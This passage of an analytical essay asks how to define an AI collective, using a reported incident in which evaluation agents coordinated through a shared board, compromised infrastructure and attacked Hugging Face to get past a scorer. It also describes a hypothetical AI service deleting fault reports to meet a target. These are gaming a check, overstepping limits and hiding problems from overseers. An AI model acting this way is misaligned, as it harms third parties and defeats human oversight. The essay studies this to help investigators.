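Small teams are a tighter candidate for the collective. Some agents found others with exactly the same task and worked with them. At least three agents that seem to have shared one task wrote to one another through a mailbox one of them had created. A team like this shared an interest in a single answer, whereas agents with different tasks shared only the problem of the scorer.

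The staff who set up the evaluation are candidates too. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they gave agents access to the shared software service on which the board ran, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and found that agents in an earlier run were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline after finding that agents had compromised it, and resumed the evaluations two days later.

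By the standard we used for the manager and the reviewer, a person is a member if their choices respond to what the other components do and help bring about the outcome. OpenAI did not detect the July activity until 19 July, so its staff did not respond to the agents between 8 and 13 July and count as an outside cause for those days. Over the whole period from May to July they did respond, but mostly by hindering the agents. The exception is the decision of 27 June, which helped the agents only because the staff misjudged what they had seen. Whether the staff were at fault is a separate question.

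### Signs of a single group

The agents developed conventions that nobody at OpenAI had given them. They wrote HOLD to ask others to pause, VETO to block a plan and "owner" for the agent in charge of a shared resource. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. Another agent looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its own copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent for taking over.

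Conventions also spread among the agents. The agent that created the first known mailbox, on 9 July, never received a message in it. Another agent had the same idea five hours later, apparently independently, and other agents copied its version. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages to mailboxes.

PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board, had little budget left when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to this successor, which went on to send hundreds of assignments. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor.

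Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, but would give the other agents information about the scorer. One agent promised to do this and reasoned, "We should obey collective." It then asked for a two-hour delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. It seems to have decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues aren't sure that it did.

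The volunteering is the best evidence for a group with its own goal, because agents that each wanted only to pass their own task would have let others take the risk. But many of the volunteers believed they had already failed. One that had a large budget left agreed to end its run after reasoning that its own prospects might be close to zero. It may have given up little, so a purely self-interested agent that was indifferent between continuing and stopping could have made the same choice. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the agents that arranged for others to receive information after their own runs had ended. One of them noted that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic.

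### Signs of separate agents

The conventions sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, but only 19 of them had published a key by the end of that day, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

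Some agents put their own task first. One agent had been the first to suggest gathering information for the others at the end of a run. It later prepared to do this itself, but dropped the plan minutes before it finished because it thought the risk to its score was too high. A few agents refused for other reasons. One judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out, and another carried on but decided not to touch a set of controls that could have deleted the company's machines.

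No single agent directed the work. While PHASEONE10841's successor was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when the attack began. An AI analysis identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, and the successor was not a primary one. Drawing the boundary around the successor and the agents it instructed would therefore miss most of the attack.

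Having several coordinators is only weak evidence against a single group, since most firms have more than eleven managers. The agents' reasons for joining matter more. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
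| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting its target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents wanted something that would have helped them individually, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Hundreds of agents with the same problem might have turned to Hugging Face on the same morning because they had all read the same promising message, like the trading programs that buy together because they follow the same news service. A researcher at OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, so some may have helped out of habit rather than to reach a common goal.

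### How the records drew a line

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts that matched signs of the break-in. When the investigators traced a sample of messages, they realised that this set covered only a minority of the activity, which OpenAI later put at roughly 30%. OpenAI then supplied the 1,196 transcripts found by searching for the message board's name, which is probably why the count of participants is also about 1,200.

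The new set was much more complete, but only as a record of that board. To check it, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them, and found the exact action behind 93. This is good evidence that few of the board's users are missing. The check can't detect agents that coordinated only elsewhere, because they would have left no messages on the board.

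Agents also used other channels. They had started a different board about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software service, and Wijk and colleagues judge that channels outside the service carried a small minority. They based this judgement mostly on scans of transcripts from agents that had also used the main board.

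OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything they read dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to the software service that day, and 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened then. But agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and some continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

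Whether the earlier and later agents belong to the same collective depends on what carried over. OpenAI wiped the old messages on 6 July, so the agents of 8 July could not read their predecessors' notes. The two groups had a common origin, since OpenAI had trained the research model while earlier agents were using such a board. By the standard we applied to the firm, the July group was probably a new collective with a shared past. After 13 July, another wave of agents found the surviving board and adopted its method of signing messages. They are more plausibly part of the same collective, but the investigation did not cover them.

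AI agents also did most of the analysis. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worry that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which would make the group look more like a single agent than it was. They could check only some of its work by hand, and found mistakes that had gone unnoticed for some time.

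### The message board and "the Board"

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, a philosophical reading of the incident, separates two things that the agents called by one name. The message board was storage, a place to leave and collect text. "The Board", with a capital letter, was a social entity that the agents produced by using the storage. He gives four reasons for treating it as an entity:

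- Nobody designed it.
- Its conventions, projects and assignments outlasted individual agents.
- It was one thing with different roles inside it, such as owners, coordinators and recruiters.
- Agents treated what came from it as a reason to act.

Grinbaum calls this *self-transcendence*, meaning that the members create an order among themselves and then experience it as a constraint from outside. His clearest example is the agent that reasoned about obeying the collective. Another is that some agents that found something alarming reported it to the board, but none alerted a human.

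He writes that the Board is more than a statistical total and less than a corporate agent, because its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous and it had no unified way of making decisions. He compares it to a queue or a market, which people create and which then constrains them. His argument doesn't settle whether the Board had a goal. A queue has rules that people follow for reasons, and it can continue after everyone in it has been replaced, but it doesn't try to achieve anything.

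The entity is also harder to separate from the storage than his distinction implies. The Board could outlast its members only because their messages stayed where later agents could read them. If we count the repair service's task board as a component because it holds part of the group's memory, we should also count the storage that held these messages.

Grinbaum also argues that the press quickly turned many agents into one character, a "swarm" or a "hive mind" that wanted and decided things. He expects such stories to acquire a founding scene, which he calls a Hermon moment after the mountain where 200 angels swear an oath in an ancient Jewish text. Nothing like an oath appears in the records. The first message was a request for help, and the conventions that gave the Board its authority came later, so any date for the start of the collective is partly a choice. Grinbaum warns that casting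 the collective as the villain may draw readers' attention away from the people who designed and supervised the agents.

### What each rule picks out

The rule of absolute control draws a separate boundary around each agent, because no agent could set another's behaviour at will. Recruiters had to persuade volunteers, who sometimes stalled. OpenAI's staff could start or stop any run, but they did not choose what the agents did.

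A rule based on communication groups together the roughly 1,200 users of the board, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Teams with identical tasks would probably appear as denser clusters within that group. The published figures don't allow a proper calculation, because Wijk and colleagues report how many messages agents addressed to each other (about 24,800 by a strict count) but not a full record of who wrote to whom.

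Under the self-maintenance rule, no agent or group of agents counts as an individual. The agents kept backups and looked after each other's files, but OpenAI supplied their computers and set their budgets. When a large group of runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all eleven main coordinators, the remaining agents could not restart them. OpenAI comes closest to being a self-sustaining unit.

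List and Pettit's account requires a procedure for forming and correcting joint views, and the agents had parts of one. Several agents thought they knew why their computing environments kept restarting, but the theory lost support after others posted counterexamples. When one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a dataset, a second vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first complied. But only 5 or 6% of the messages that weren't files used conventions such as HOLD and VETO, and no procedure covered everyone. A few small teams come close to meeting the condition, but the board as a whole probably doesn't.

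A fit-based rule needs a goal, and the most promising candidate is finding a way past the scorer that any agent could use. Most of the activity on the board served this goal from the evening of 9 July until the attack. The goal predicts some things that the goal of passing one's own task doesn't, such as free sharing, the handover of notes and experiments that helped only others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work to concentrate on their own task. With this goal, the collective includes the agents that worked on getting past the scorer, whether or not they attacked Hugging Face, but not those that used the board only to solve their own task.

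Nobody has compared this description with a mechanical one, such as that agents comply with most requests from other agents. The veto counts slightly against the mechanical description, since one agent blocked another's plan. A better test would be to send agents requests that plainly did nothing for the common project and see whether they complied. But OpenAI has locked away the research model, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it, so new cases would have to come from other models.

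| Rule | Unit it picks out |
|---|---|
| Absolute control | Each agent alone |
| Communication | The roughly 1,200 users of the board, with smaller teams inside |
| Self-maintenance | No group of agents, and at most OpenAI as a whole |
| Shared procedure | Some small teams, but probably not the whole board |
| Fit | The users of the board who worked on the scorer |

Under both the control and self-maintenance rules, the agents formed no unit of their own. The communication and fit rules both include most of the board's users. Although most headlines were about the 700 attackers, none of the rules selects them as the collective, because the attack was one branch of a larger project and agents moved in and out of it. Only a boundary around the whole company would include the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board.

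The agreement between communication and fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the same transcripts, and OpenAI collected most of those by searching for the board's name. If fifty agents had worked together on the scorer through another channel and never visited the board, they should have been candidates under the fit-based rule, but no one would have had their records.

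## How can an investigator fix the unit in advance?

When OpenAI collected transcripts by searching for one message board's name, the search term largely determined which agents could count as members. Investigators can instead set that boundary deliberately, before they see any results. Sociologists who study networks of friends, colleagues or firms have done this for decades, because they must decide whom to include before they can measure a network.

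### Whom network researchers include

In 1983, the sociologists Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky called this the *boundary specification problem* and distinguished two approaches. Realists adopt the boundary that participants recognise, such as membership of a family. Nominalists draw a boundary that suits their research question. They might study everyone who lives within a mile of a factory, even if those people have never thought of themselves as a group.

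Borgatti and Halgin (2011), in *On Network Theory*, favour nominalism. They describe realists slightly differently, as people who believe there is one true network to discover. In their view, friendship and advice-seeking form different networks, and the research question determines which to use. They make an exception for groups, which have insiders and outsiders. They say it would be wrong to study gangs in Los Angeles by counting every young man in an area as a member.

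A goal-directed collective is more like a gang than a network in this respect, because an investigator can propose any candidate but can't decide whether it pursues a goal. The realist approach is also harder to use with AI agents, since an agent may believe it belongs to a team only because its instructions mention one. The agents that wrote about "the Board" in July 2026 are better evidence, because nobody at OpenAI had told them such a group existed.

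Laumann and his co-authors also described three ways to select members. *Social Network Analysis* (Marin and Wellman, 2011) illustrates them with a study of heart researchers. Each method has a counterpart in the Hugging Face incident.

| Basis | Heart researchers | July 2026 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Staff of hospital cardiology departments | Every agent OpenAI launched for the test | Most may have had no contact with each other |
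| Event | People who went to at least two cardiology conferences in three years | Every agent that attacked Hugging Face | The event may be the thing the investigator wants to explain |
| Relation | Authors in a leading journal, their co-authors, and so on | PHASEONE10841, the agents it wrote to, and so on | There may be no natural place to stop |

The last risk appears quickly in the repair service. If we start from the planner and follow the messages, the first step adds the manager and the task board, the second adds the four workers, and the third adds the test server and the reviewer. A fourth step would reach the rest of the company. Marin and Wellman note that researchers often combine the methods, for example by studying only people who both work in cardiology departments and attend the conferences.

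### How much damage a wrong boundary does

*Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2006) gives an example with seven people in which leaving out one well-connected person cuts the average number of contacts by a quarter. Kossinets then took a real network of 16,726 physicists, linked if they had written a paper together, removed some at random, and measured the network again.

The average number of co-authors was off by 10% when about a tenth of the physicists were missing, and the size of the largest connected group was off by 10% when only 8% were. But the tendency of a person's co-authors to work with each other hardly changed, even with half the physicists missing. So the harm from missing members depends on what the investigator measures. An agency test that relies on how many components the group can reach may be more sensitive to missing members than one that relies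 on how tightly small teams work together.

In practice, omissions are rarely random. Leaving the task board out of the repair service would remove 180 of the 402 daily messages, or 45%. Leaving out the manager would remove only two, though those two may matter more.

An investigator can also include outsiders by mistake. *Measurement Error in Network Data* distinguishes six kinds of error: missing members, missing links, false members, false links, several members wrongly merged into one, and one member wrongly split into several. The last two are especially likely with AI agents, because logs may list four copies of a model under one name or one agent under several.

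Investigators also cannot avoid the problem by collecting everything and choosing a boundary later. Prell cites work in which applying different boundary rules to the same network data gave significantly different results on the same measure.

### One company or several?

In American competition law, a court has to decide whether the defendants are one entity or several before it can judge their conduct. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two parties, so two defendants that count as one entity can't have conspired with each other.

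In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court overturned a jury's finding that a steel company and its wholly owned subsidiary had conspired against a new competitor. The Court held that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary have the same interests and are under common control. A company can run a business as a department or as a separate subsidiary, and the Court thought this choice shouldn't decide whether the company had conspired. Its criterion therefore prevents one kind of gerrymandering, in which someone turns one actor into two by registering another company.

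*American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) concerned the opposite move. The league's teams had pooled their trademarks in a joint company, which gave one manufacturer the exclusive right to make their branded headwear. American Needle, a rival that lost its licence, sued. The league argued that it was a single entity when it licensed the trademarks, and two lower courts ruled for it. The law professor Waxman explains that the Supreme Court reversed those decisions because the teams were independent centres of decision-making.

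The law firm Kelley Drye (2010) quotes the test as whether the parties are "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests", so that their agreement leaves the market with fewer independent decision-makers. The teams met this test because they compete for fans, players and clothing sales. They need each other to play a match, but that didn't make them one entity. The Court compared them to a maker of nuts and a maker of bolts, whose products are useless apart but who can still conspire.

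The criterion is less clear between complete ownership and open competition. Reed Smith (2010) warned that, read literally, it could count a company and a subsidiary with some outside shareholders as two actors, contrary to the common-sense treatment of such companies. Lawyers at Pillsbury noted that some acts of a joint venture may still count as one actor's, but that it is unclear which. The government had proposed asking whether the parties had "effectively merged" the relevant part of their business, but the Court found it unnecessary to adopt that test.

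The unit question also overlaps with the question of harm, because asking whether an agreement removes independent decision-makers is close to asking whether it reduces competition. Courts still reach separate verdicts on the two. The Congressional Research Service's *NFL, Member Teams Not a "Single Entity" Immune to Prosecution* (2010) points out that the teams could be several actors and still have acted lawfully, since members of some joint ventures must cooperate to have a product to sell.

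Under the criterion, separate interests and independent decisions should go together, but with AI systems they might not. Suppose two competing shops let copies of the same model set their prices. The shops have separate interests, so they look like two actors, but it is less clear that their decisions are independent. In the repair service, one company owns everything and employs the two people, so by this criterion the whole service would be one actor. That might be right for a competition case, but it wouldn't help an engineer who wants to know which part is deleting fault reports.

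### An advance procedure for the repair service

The legal cases suggest writing down a general criterion before looking at what the parties did. Suppose the company finds that someone or something has deleted open fault reports. It could proceed as follows, using a copy of the service and invented reports so that no customer is affected.

1. *State the question.* The company asks whether the service will delete open reports to meet the one-day target when more faults arrive than it can repair and the manager does nothing. An engineer choosing which component to switch off tonight would have to ask something narrower.
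2. *List the components.* The list contains the usual nine, with each worker instance counted separately. It also names things the company expects to leave out, such as customers and the model's developer, so that others can object.
3. *Choose a rule and write it down.* The company decides to join components that exchanged more than 20 messages a day in March, before the deletions began. Any cut-off is open to dispute, but a written one lets others see what happens when they change it.
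4. *Fix the unit and the period.* The rule gives a group of seven: the planner, the task board, the four workers and the test server. The trial will last 20 working days. A crashed worker can be replaced by another copy, but a new planning model would end the trial.
5. *Run the test.* On ten days, the company sends far more reports than the service can handle, and on the other ten it sends the usual number. The reviewer and the manager are outside the unit, so they give fixed responses. The group passes if it deletes open reports on at least eight of the overloaded days and at most one of the ordinary days.
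6. *Repeat the test on a few stated alternatives.* The company names these before the first trial. Here it uses the groups that cut-offs of 1, 10 and 35 messages would produce.
7. *Report every verdict.* The report presents the result for the group of seven as the main one and lists the others beside it.

These invented results show why the last two steps matter. No group deleted open reports on an ordinary day.

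| Cut-off | Candidate collective | Overloaded days with deletions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (main) | Planner, board, workers, server | 9 of 10 | Pass |
| 10 | The same, plus the reviewer | 9 of 10 | Pass |
| 1 | All nine components | 2 of 10 | Fail |
| 35 | Planner and board | 0 of 10 | Fail |
| 35 | Workers and server | 1 of 10 | Fail |

Researchers call this kind of repetition *sensitivity analysis*. The verdict depends on the manager but not on the reviewer. When the manager is free to respond, he notices the large number of reports and relaxes the target, and the deletions nearly stop. Neither half of the group of seven deletes many reports on its own. The company can therefore say that the seven will hide faults when nobody supervises them, and that an attentive manager usually prevents it. If it published only the third row, it could claim that the service has no tendency to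 hide faults.

Fixing the unit in advance stops people from choosing the boundary to fit the results, but they can still choose it to fit the results they expect. A company that knows its planner can't delete anything could announce beforehand that it will test only the planner. Someone without a stake in the answer should therefore choose the rule for drawing the boundary, or at least add some of the alternatives.

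Investigators may also discover a component they didn't list, such as a file the workers use to exchange notes. They can then draw a new boundary, but they should still report the original verdict and treat the new boundary as one they found by searching.

Sometimes nobody can list the members in advance. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and couldn't have predicted which would cooperate. It could still have written a membership rule beforehand, such as including any agent that reads from or writes to storage that another agent also uses.

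An investigator can also adopt an existing definition. Miehling and colleagues count the person who sets the task and approves actions as part of an agentic system, and treat all other people and agentic systems as its environment. An existing definition can't be tailored to a particular incident, but it can give the wrong boundary in unusual ones. Under this one, agents meant to work alone would each count as a separate system, so an investigator who applied it strictly could miss a group like the one that formed in July 2026.

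### Records that identify who acted

An investigator can't apply any of these rules without records that connect actions to components. For the repair service, useful logs would contain:

- an identifier for each instance and conversation, and the version of the weights and instructions it was using
- the message or event that prompted each action
- the name of any person who typed an instruction, approved an action or changed a setting
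- both the sending and the receipt of every message
- every read and write on the task board, including deletions

Having both sender and receiver record each message protects against missing logs. If the company has lost the logs of 20% of components at random and only senders record messages, about 20% of messages are lost. If receivers also record them, only about 4% are lost, because both logs must be missing. Kossinets found a similar effect with people. When co-authors could still name the physicists who did not respond, the measured average number of co-authors stayed within 10% of the true value until about 30% of physicists did not respond.

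An account name isn't enough to identify who acted. Li reports that the Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and called the division between human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". Researchers would have learned much more from a log of who or what had prompted each post than they did from the timing of the posts.

The company must also keep the logs of components that nobody suspects. Otherwise, its choice of which logs to keep sets the boundary, and no later investigator can undo that.

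### When the boundary has to be found by searching

After an unexpected incident, investigators may have no sensible rule for choosing a group in advance and may want to test many. Some groups may then pass by luck. The simplest safeguard is to choose the boundary using one half of the record and test it on the other half, the *held-out data*.

The two halves of the data should be as independent as possible. If investigators put odd-numbered minutes in one half and even-numbered minutes in the other, a single burst of activity will appear in both, and a chance pattern will seem to repeat. Holding out later weeks is better. The held-out half can test only one choice of group, because if that group fails and the investigators go back for another, the held-out data have become part of the search.

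An investigator can also correct for the number of candidate groups, for example by dividing the pass threshold by that number. With the repair service's 502 groups, a 5% threshold becomes 0.05/502, or about 0.0001. This keeps the chance of any false pass at 5% or less, however much the groups overlap. But no group could meet that threshold in a ten-trial test like the one we began with, because a group that succeeds by luck half the time gets a perfect score about once in a thousand tests. The test would need at least 14 trials, and with exactly 14, all would have to succeed.

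Each safeguard also makes investigators miss more real collectives. Suppose the investigators have 40 days of records. A group without the goal succeeds on half the days by luck, and a group with the goal succeeds on 80%.

| Method | Successes needed | Real collectives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test one group chosen in advance | 26 of 40 | 1% |
| Search 18 stated groups and correct | 30 of 40 | 16% |
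| Search all 502 groups and correct | 32 of 40 | 41% |
| Choose on 20 days and test on the other 20 | 15 of 20 | 20%, plus the cases where the first half points to the wrong group |

The extra misses in the last row could be numerous. Over the first 20 days, the real collective succeeds 16 times on average, but about three of the other 501 groups would do at least as well by luck. If the groups' results were independent, the real one would rank first without a tie only about 31% of the time. Investigators could carry the best five groups forward, which makes it more likely that the real one is among them. But after correcting for five tests, they would need 16 successes out of 20, and would miss a real collective 37% of the time even if it was one of the five.

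The 18 groups in the second row come from counting the four workers as one member and considering only groups whose members are connected by messages. This narrower search misses far fewer collectives of the expected kind, but it would never find a collective of just two of the workers.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they look for clusters of disease on a map, since a cluster could be anywhere and of any size. They often use *scan statistics*. In the version Martin Kulldorff published in 1997, a computer tries circles of many sizes all over the map and finds the one with the most surprising excess of cases. It then scatters the same number of cases at random among the population, typically 999 times, and finds the most surprising circle each time. If the circle from the real data ranks among the top 50 of the 1,000, the excess is statistically significant at the 5% level. Because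 the computer repeats the whole search on each simulated map, nobody needs to count the circles or work out how much they overlap.

Investigators could do this for the repair service by shuffling the dates in each component's records separately. This would remove any coordination between components but preserve each one's habits. The investigators would then find the best of the 502 groups in each shuffled record and compare these with the best group in the real records. They should swap Mondays only with other Mondays, because otherwise the shuffling would also remove the weekly rush of reports, and components that were merely busy at the same time would appear to be coordinating.

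This method allows for overlap, so it usually misses fewer cases than dividing by 502. It can still miss groups of an unexpected shape. A search through groups connected by known channels is bad at finding agents that use a secret channel, just as a search using circles is bad at finding disease along a winding river.

Particle physicists call the problem the *look-elsewhere effect*. In December 2015, the ATLAS experiment at CERN found an excess of photon pairs with a combined energy near 750 gigaelectronvolts. The odds of a chance excess that large were roughly 1 in 6,000 at that energy alone, but roughly 1 in 40 after the physicists allowed for all the other energies at which one could have appeared. A data set several times larger, collected the next year, showed no excess.

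Physicists usually claim a discovery only when chance would produce so strong a result less than about once in three million tries, so a real but faint particle can go unrecognised for years while they collect more data. Incident investigators often can't wait or collect more. If a group of agents existed for five days before its operator deleted it, a strict correction for the number of groups tried may leave investigators unable to conclude anything. They can then report the best-fitting group as a suspicion, state how many they tried, and let others decide whether the risk justifies acting on it.

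### Studying the process instead

In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch suggested paying attention to *robust agent-agnostic processes*, which lead to the same result whichever agents carry them out. In his main example, companies hand over more and more of their management and production to AI systems, because companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other and slowly use up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Stopping one company would achieve little, because others would take its place.

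Investigators who adopt this approach can replace components and see whether the harm returns, without deciding which of the 502 groups is the collective. Suppose the company tries the repair service with three planning models, four sets of workers and two managers, which makes 24 combinations. If open reports disappear in 22 of them, the likely cause is something all the combinations share, such as the one-day target or the permission to delete. Changing the target could then help more than replacing the planner.

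The approach also fits part of the Hugging Face case. Agents were cooperating again within days of OpenAI wiping their predecessors' messages. Whether the two groups were the same collective matters less if shared storage and impossible tasks would have led almost any such agents to cooperate. This only partly tests the idea, because the groups had a common origin in training.

A process can be robust without being goal-directed, as when rainwater reaches the sea through whichever channels are open. If deletions continue after every replacement, the investigator knows that the harm is hard to stop, but not whether anything is working to keep it going. To find out, the investigator could block one route and see whether the components look for another.

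The approach also still requires investigators to draw a boundary, because they must decide what to replace and what to hold fixed. If they replace the planner, the workers and the manager but keep the target, they treat the target as part of the process and the manager as interchangeable. A manager who wrote the target would benefit from that choice.

Treating the process as the unit also doesn't help an engineer decide which instances to shut down tonight, because on that view the harm doesn't depend on particular ones. A court has the same difficulty, because it needs a defendant and can't fine a process. If every planning model deletes reports under the one-day target, the company can reasonably say that no particular model is to blame. But someone set the target, and someone gave the service permission to delete. To find those people and judge what they could have foreseen, an investigator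 must again ask who was involved, at which level and over what period.
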